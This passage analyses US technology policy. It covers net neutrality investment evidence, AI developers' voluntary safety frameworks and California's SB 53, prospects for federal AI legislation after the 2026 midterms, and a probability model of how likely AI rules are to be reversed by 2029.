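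California's net neutrality law changed AT&T's behaviour across the country almost three years after the federal repeal. AT&T had exempted its own video services from customers' data limits, a practice called zero-rating, and let other companies pay for the same treatment. In March 2021 it ended the programme in every state. Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supports California's ban, argued in *In a Win for the Open Internet, AT&T Stops Zero-Rating* (2021) that the programme had given AT&T's video an advantage over competitors. AT&T blamed the state law in *Impact of California 'Net Neutrality' Law on Free Data Services* (2021), explaining that the internet does not recognise state borders. The 2015 federal order had not banned zero-rating outright, so in this respect AT&T ended up under a stricter rule than the one the FCC had repealed.

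Supporters of repealing net neutrality had promised more investment in networks, but the first figures conflicted. The four largest providers spent $56.9 billion in 2018, down from $57.1 billion in 2017, according to Fortune (2019). The industry's trade association, USTelecom, counted more companies and reported a rise from $72 billion to $75 billion, according to Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC's central argument for repealing net neutrality*. The repeal was in force for barely half of 2018, and Sprint, whose spending rose by $1.3 billion, said the increase had nothing to do with net neutrality.

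In *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*, Hooton used quarterly figures from American telecommunications firms for 2009 to 2018 to compare how investment changed around each net neutrality decision. He counted newly committed spending, because the spending reported in a given year often reflects decisions made long before. He found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 rules had any effect on investment. His evidence on the repeal is thinner because the data end in September 2018, less than four months after the repeal took effect.

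Briglauer and Yoo (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Net Neutrality Rules in the Mobile Sector*, reached the opposite conclusion from a review of published studies. All four investment studies in their table found that net neutrality reduced investment. Briglauer co-wrote one of the four, which compared fibre construction in different countries, and another measured share prices rather than spending. The table leaves out Hooton's paper. The FCC considered much of the same literature in 2024 and called it inconclusive.

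Longer averages don't isolate the rules' effect on investment either. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts investment at an average of $78 billion a year in 2014 to 2019, which includes years with and without the strict rules, and $90.4 billion a year in 2020 to 2024, which includes the pandemic and the construction of 5G networks. Net neutrality rules probably affected investment much less than changes in technology and demand did. Providers who expected the rules to keep changing also had little reason to plan a network around the version in force.

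### AI developers since January 2025

Most of what AI developers published about safety came from voluntary promises, which were still in place after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Safety work had looked easy to cut at the time because most of its costs are recurring, including researchers' salaries, computing time for tests, and a new safety report for each model.

Several companies published their first safety frameworks only after the order was withdrawn. These set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the two companies had agreed to in August 2024, also continued.

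Foreign rules gave developers another reason to continue compliance and safety work. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

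AI developers cut back on the documentation that should accompany each release, usually a system card or model card that reports the model's test results and known risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. It published its final safety framework that same month, three months after its own deadline.

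OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Competition explains these changes at least as well as the change of president does, because no federal rule had required any of the documents.

Safety staffing is harder to track because developers don't publish regular counts. The best-known cuts came while Biden was still president. OpenAI dissolved its team working on control of superhuman AI in May 2024, and another that advised on readiness for advanced AI that October.

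California's SB 53 has turned some of the voluntary work into a legal duty. A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This closes part of the gap in the Comcast case. A developer can still weaken its promises, but it has to explain the change publicly. Anthropic published its framework for the law in December 2025 and said that it formalised practices the company already followed.

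### Lawsuits, insurers and a company's own view of the risk

Lawsuits can lead firms to do new safety work that no rule requires. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. This is only one case, and OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and state attorneys general.

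The evidence that insurers keep firms doing safety work is weaker. They could require it as a condition of cover, but in late 2025 several American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves a firm with more of its own risk, which may encourage caution, but it also removes an outsider who might have checked the firm's work.

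Some work continues because the company believes the danger is real. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to its Claude Opus 4 model, though no federal rule required it, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This motive is the hardest for outsiders to check, and a company can change its mind without telling anyone unless a law like SB 53 makes it explain.

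### Asking for one federal standard

Firms frustrated by repeated rule changes often ask Congress for a single national law. Comcast complained of "regulatory ping pong" in 2018 and asked for legislation, and AT&T also asked for it when it ended its free-data programme. A statute would outlast changes at the FCC and could override California's stricter law.

Firms that ask for certainty therefore usually have a preferred level of strictness too. The utilities wanted to keep limits they already met, and GM wanted one national programme when the national programme was about to get looser. AI developers are similarly divided. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testing. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed that May and endorsed SB 53 in September, although it said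 it would prefer a federal standard.

A federal law could make safety work more stable if it replaced state laws with comparable duties, because developers could then plan around one set of rules that the next president could not easily cancel. If it displaced state laws and put little in their place, it could remove one of the main reasons safety work continues. Developers in the United States would then be left with their own promises, the threat of lawsuits, and whatever European law required.

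## How likely are today's AI rules to be reversed?

Trump's order against state AI laws has about a 56% chance of being revoked by the end of 2029. The same method gives about 40% for the White House memorandum on agencies' use of AI and about 30% for the November 2026 rule on chips. A federal AI statute, if Congress passes one in 2027, would have less than a 5% chance of repeal by the end of 2029. These estimates combine counted cases with judgement, and all but the first rely mostly on judgement.

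### The political calendar

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will control both for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). While votes were still being counted, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) put them at 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, and Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer later wrote that the totals could reach 261 and 56.

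| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | Democrats take over both chambers |
| Until January 20, 2029 | Trump can veto any bill or resolution |
| Between mid-May and mid-August 2028 | The look-back period probably begins |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election |
| January 2029 | A new Congress and a new president take office |
| About May 2029 | Last chance to cancel late-2028 rules under the CRA |

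Democrats will be able to pass CRA resolutions from January, but Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even with 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. The new Congress can vote on the November chip rule, because the CRA allows each new session to review rules issued late in the previous one, but the vote would be largely symbolic. Republicans will no longer have the majorities they used to cancel 22 agency actions in 2025.

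The Act becomes powerful again in 2029 if one party holds Congress and the presidency. A Democratic government could then cancel AI rules that Trump's agencies finished in the second half of 2028, so those agencies have good reason to finish them by that spring. Democrats might still hesitate to cancel a chip rule, because the Act's ban on similar rules could stop them from writing a stricter one.

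### What Congress might pass

Republicans can no longer preempt state AI laws without Democratic votes. Preemption is now most likely as part of a deal in which Congress overrides some state laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Such deals can collapse quickly. In 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reached a deal on the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Blackburn abandoned it within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

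The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 was a trade of this kind. Its 269 pages combined the three-year freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. A later president would then have needed Congress to end them.

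By late July the pair had a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) thought it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. In August, in response to an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was competing with dozens of others (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

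People who follow AI policy closely disagree about what happens next. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and to have narrower preemption. With 56 seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because some of his advisers could lose their jobs over the election defeat, and AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

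Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, were much less confident. They expect the party to divide into several camps. Some want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, others want independent audits and chip controls, and a cautious group would begin with disclosure duties that California and New York already impose. One party insider told them, "There is no plan." Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver, but she is promoting a bill she sponsors.

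Hashim's case is strongest on the Senate arithmetic and weakest on whether Trump would sign a bill. Trump moved towards testing in his June order, but that order is voluntary, and he could veto a bill requiring government approval of models. Members of Congress also have to agree on preemption, and disagreement over it has blocked every general proposal so far. A fair estimate is a one-in-three chance that Congress enacts a law regulating frontier AI by the end of 2027, and a one-in-two chance by the end of 2029.

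### The formula

The chance that officials reverse a federal policy by December 31, 2029 is roughly

P = p × a × c × s + (1 − p) × r

- p is the chance that the presidency changes party in January 2029.
- a is the chance that the new leadership then tries to reverse the policy.
- c is the chance that it finishes by the end of 2029, if it tries.
- s is the chance that the reversal survives in court, if it finishes.
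- r is the chance of reversal if the presidency does not change party.

Reversal here means formal repeal, replacement with a substantially different policy, or an announced end to enforcement. The formula gives the odds of losing a policy in one of these ways and does not cover delays or partial changes, which are more common than any of the three.

Before the midterms, betting markets gave the Democrats about a 60% chance of winning back the presidency in 2028. Draeger's *Democrats Gain Early Betting Market Edge for 2028* (2026) reported 60% in April, and CryptoSlate's *Which party wins 2028 US Presidential Election?* (2026) reported a Polymarket price of 58.5% in June. Prediction Hunt, a site that compares markets, showed 61% for the Democrats and 38.5% for the Republicans. Torres's *GOP Vs. Dems* (2026) reported that one exchange had the parties close to even in March.

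The Democrats' chances have probably improved since then. The day after the midterms, Polymarket's price for Jon Ossoff, Georgia's Democratic senator, to win the presidency was 18%, up from 10.5% (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Odds Put Ossoff Ahead in Early 2028 Presidential Field*, 2026). Some of that gain came from other Democrats, but the Republican favourite, Vice President JD Vance, also lost ground (Ornedo, *Knives Out for JD Vance as His 2028 Chances Tank*, 2026). The central value of p here is therefore 65%.

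Past elections suggest a higher chance that the White House will change parties. Draeger notes that when no incumbent is running, the president's party has won only once since Herbert Hoover, in 1988. It lost the other seven such elections from 1952 to 2024, or 88% of the total, but eight elections are too few to justify an estimate that high, so the high value is 75%. Market prices also deserve some caution. The June price rested on only $1.9 million of trading, and 1% of accounts made 68% of Polymarket's midterm bets, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

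### Four federal policies

The next table gives low, central and high values in percent for four policies. M marks an input based on counted cases or market prices, and J marks a judgement. The low, central and high values of p are 55, 65 and 75 in every column. They are M inputs that were then adjusted by judgement.

| Input | Order against state AI laws | Memorandum on agencies' use of AI | Chip rule, November 2026 | Federal AI statute, if passed in 2027 |
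|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: tries | 60 / 80 / 95 J | 50 / 70 / 90 J | 10 / 20 / 40 J | 5 / 10 / 30 J |
| c: finishes | 95 / 100 / 100 M | 50 / 70 / 90 J | 50 / 80 / 90 J | 5 / 10 / 25 J |
| s: survives | 100 / 100 / 100 J | 100 / 100 / 100 J | 90 / 95 / 100 J | 100 / 100 / 100 J |
| r: no turnover | 5 / 10 / 15 M | 10 / 15 / 25 J | 10 / 25 / 40 J | 1 / 3 / 8 J |

In the central case, the order against state AI laws has a 56% chance of being reversed (0.65 × 0.80 × 1 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.10). A president can revoke an order on the first day, so the estimate depends almost entirely on who wins the election and whether that person wants to revoke it. The value of r, 0.10, is based on the historical rate at which presidents revoke orders in the next term, about 11%.

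The formula leaves out the possibility that Trump reverses a policy himself in 2027 or 2028 and a Democrat then wins. If all of r came from Trump, the chance of reversal would be r + (1 − r) × p × a × c × s. The last column of the next table uses this version.

| Policy | Low | Central | High | Central, if Trump could act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws | 34% | 56% | 75% | 57% |
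| Memorandum on agencies' use of AI | 18% | 37% | 67% | 42% |
| Chip rule | 7% | 19% | 37% | 32% |
| Federal AI statute | Under 1% | 2% | 8% | 4% |

The low and high columns set every input to its extreme at once, so the true range is probably narrower.

The chance of reversal is much lower for a less divisive order. Biden left Trump's first two AI orders alone, and a Democratic president might build on the June 2026 order on voluntary testing. If a is 40% for that order, its chance of reversal is 30%. For an average executive order, a is about 15% and the chance of reversal is 13%.

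Trump's budget office replaced Biden's AI memorandum 73 days after the inauguration, but Biden's officials had taken 38 months to write the original. A new Democratic administration would probably want its own version and might not finish it by the end of 2029. Trump's version also kept much of Biden's, so the next replacement may be only a partial reversal.

**The chip rule.** Tighter limits on China's access to chips have support in both parties, and the November rule returned partway to Biden's approach, so a Democratic president would have little reason to scrap it. The greater risk is Trump, who loosened and then tightened controls on China during 2026 and could loosen them again in another deal with Beijing. The last column is therefore the better guide for this rule.

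Export controls are also easier to repeal than most rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from notice and comment and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a new administration faces little risk of the court defeats that agencies suffered in Trump's first term. This is why c and s are much higher for export controls than for an EPA rule. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule long before they repeal it, as they did with the Diffusion Rule.

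Repealing a federal AI statute would take 60 votes in the Senate, and a Democratic president would be more likely to ask for a stricter law than for repeal. Its implementation would be less secure. If the statute leaves details to an agency, Trump's appointees would write the first rules. A complex rule takes two to three years, so rules under a law passed in spring 2027 would either be finished during the look-back period or be left to the next administration. Trump's officials could also decline to enforce the law while they are in office. The statute is therefore likely to last, but its early rules are likely to change.

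New officials repealed four of the six Biden-era AI policies that faced turnover. As a rough check, multiplying that rate by a 65% chance of turnover (p) gives 43%, which is close to the memorandum's figure and a little above the average for the three existing policies. The check isn't independent, because the same six cases also shaped the judgements.

### A state statute

State laws need a different formula, because the presidency matters less than the state's own politics, Congress and the courts. A company cares whether a duty still binds it, so this version counts preemption and court rulings along with repeal:

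P = 1 − (1 − h) × (1 − m) × (1 − j)

Here h is the chance that the state repeals or guts the law, m is the chance that Congress preempts it, and j is the chance that a court strikes it down. We get m by multiplying the chance that Congress passes a frontier AI statute by the chance that such a statute would override the state law. The table applies this to California's SB 53, and every input is a judgement.

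| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: California repeals or guts it | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Congress passes a frontier AI statute by the end of 2029 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| That statute overrides SB 53's duties | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| m: preemption (the two rows above, multiplied) | 5% | 20% | 42% |
| j: a court strikes it down | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| **P: the duties no longer apply under state law** | **9%** | **28%** | **55%** |

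Most of the risk comes from Congress. Without preemption, the central estimate of reversal is 10%. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of California's legislature, so the chance of a change in party control there adds very little. Most of h allows for lawmakers changing their minds while the same party is in power, as happened when Colorado ended its law. A statute that replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties would count as a reversal in the table, although it would barely change a developer's work.

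Changes in party control matter more in other states. Texas has had an AI law in force since January 2026, and Hashim reports that Texas and Georgia have both elected Democratic governors. A governor can't repeal a statute alone, but Texas will soon provide an example of what happens to an AI law after a partial change of control.

Federal pressure can also stop a state law without preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, died in the state Senate that year after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Such pressure probably works best on bills that haven't passed and on legislators from the president's own party.

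### Four ways AI may differ

**The technology changes quickly.** Irwin and colleagues describe a report on progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, rules that refer to a particular kind of model or chip go out of date sooner, and officials of either party will need to rewrite them, which raises r. If r for the memorandum doubled to 30%, its estimate in the last column would rise from 42% to 52%. Many of those rewrites would be updates rather than reversals, and a careful forecast should count them separately.

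**Opinion on AI does not follow party lines.** *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the politics of AI into six groups, including populists on both the left and the right. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a single backlash that has put Senator Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes.

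If AI splits both parties, a change in the party in power is less useful for predicting whether a rule will be reversed. A Democrat would be less likely to undo a Republican's policy, and a Republican successor would be more likely to. For the order against state laws, lowering a (the chance that a Democrat reverses it) to 60% and raising r (the chance that a Republican successor does) to 25% reduces the estimated chance of reversal from 56% to 48%. Public hostility to AI also makes loosening a rule riskier than tightening it, for either party.

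SB 53 binds only a few developers, so fewer companies have reason to press for repeal than under Colorado's original law. But a small group can negotiate changes quietly, which makes weakening more likely relative to repeal. This has little effect on the estimates for the four federal policies because, of the four, only a future statute would resemble SB 53.

**Presidents now control the commissions.** *Trump v. Slaughter* lets reversals at the FTC start sooner, which raises c, the chance of finishing in time. If the FTC adopts its draft policy on the accuracy of AI answers, and a is 90% and r is 10%, raising c from 50% to 80% raises the chance of reversal from 33% to 50%. This is probably the largest of the four effects, but its size depends on how quickly the Senate confirms new commissioners.

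### Should a company build compliance capacity now?

In most cases, a firm should pay for compliance now, because the chance of reversal is below the 31% threshold from the earlier investment example. This is true of SB 53, at 28%, and of a federal statute. The chip rule is close to the threshold, at 19% to 32%, but waiting isn't realistic because a company that ignored the rule in 2027 could still face penalties in 2032, whoever was then in charge.

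That threshold also assumes that the firm pays everything at the start. Most AI compliance costs recur, so a company can stop paying them if the rule is reversed. If Congress preempts SB 53 in 2029, a developer that complied in 2027 and 2028 will have paid only for years when the law was in force. Waiting makes sense only for large one-off costs that serve a single rule, and few of today's AI rules impose them.

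A developer has more reason to worry that AI rules will become stricter than that they will be reversed. If Hashim is right, models may need government approval before release. If the cautious Democrats prevail, Congress may copy the disclosure duties that California already imposes. Testing staff, records of safety decisions and a system for reporting incidents would be useful in both cases and in Europe. Designing this work too closely around one law's forms would make less sense, because the developer would have to start again when those forms change.

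Firms need to do almost nothing to prepare for Trump's two orders, since one is aimed at state governments and the other is voluntary. A firm that sells AI to federal agencies should prepare for the memorandum and expect it to be replaced by one with much the same core.

### How to word the forecast

Many reversals are partial, so people may disagree about the answer to a question that asks only whether a rule "will be reversed." After the 2024 election, Transformer forecast that Trump would probably repeal Biden's AI order and replace it with something else. Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025. Whether he replaced it as forecast depends on whether the replacement is the order he signed three days later or the order on testing he signed in June 2026.

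Whether the Commerce Department would rescind the Diffusion Rule in 2025 had no clear answer, because the department announced a rescission but left the rule's text in place. A forecasting question should therefore be settled by a specific document, such as the Code of Federal Regulations on a given date, with enforcement covered by a separate question. It should also specify whether a court ruling counts, since judges ended the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules before new officials could.

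For a law with several duties, the simplest solution is to list them in advance and count how many survive. For SB 53, the question could be:

> How many of these four duties will a large AI developer still have on December 31, 2029, under SB 53 or a federal law that replaced it? (1) Publish a safety framework. (2) Publish a report with each new frontier model. (3) Report serious safety incidents to the government. (4) Publish any significant change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

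The answers can then form three ordered outcomes: kept (all four duties remain), weakened (one to three remain) and gone (none remain). Say two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give "gone" a 20% chance. Ana gives 50% to "kept" and 30% to "weakened", while Ben gives 20% to "kept" and 60% to "weakened". If all four duties disappear, they would score equally on a yes-or-no question about repeal, although Ben came closer because he put more weight on "weakened", which is nearer to "gone".

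Ben's forecast does better than Ana's on the ranked probability score, which forecasters use for ordered outcomes. At each boundary between outcomes, the calculation takes the probability placed below the boundary, subtracts 1 if the true outcome lies below it and 0 if not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. Ana's score is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89, and Ben's is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.
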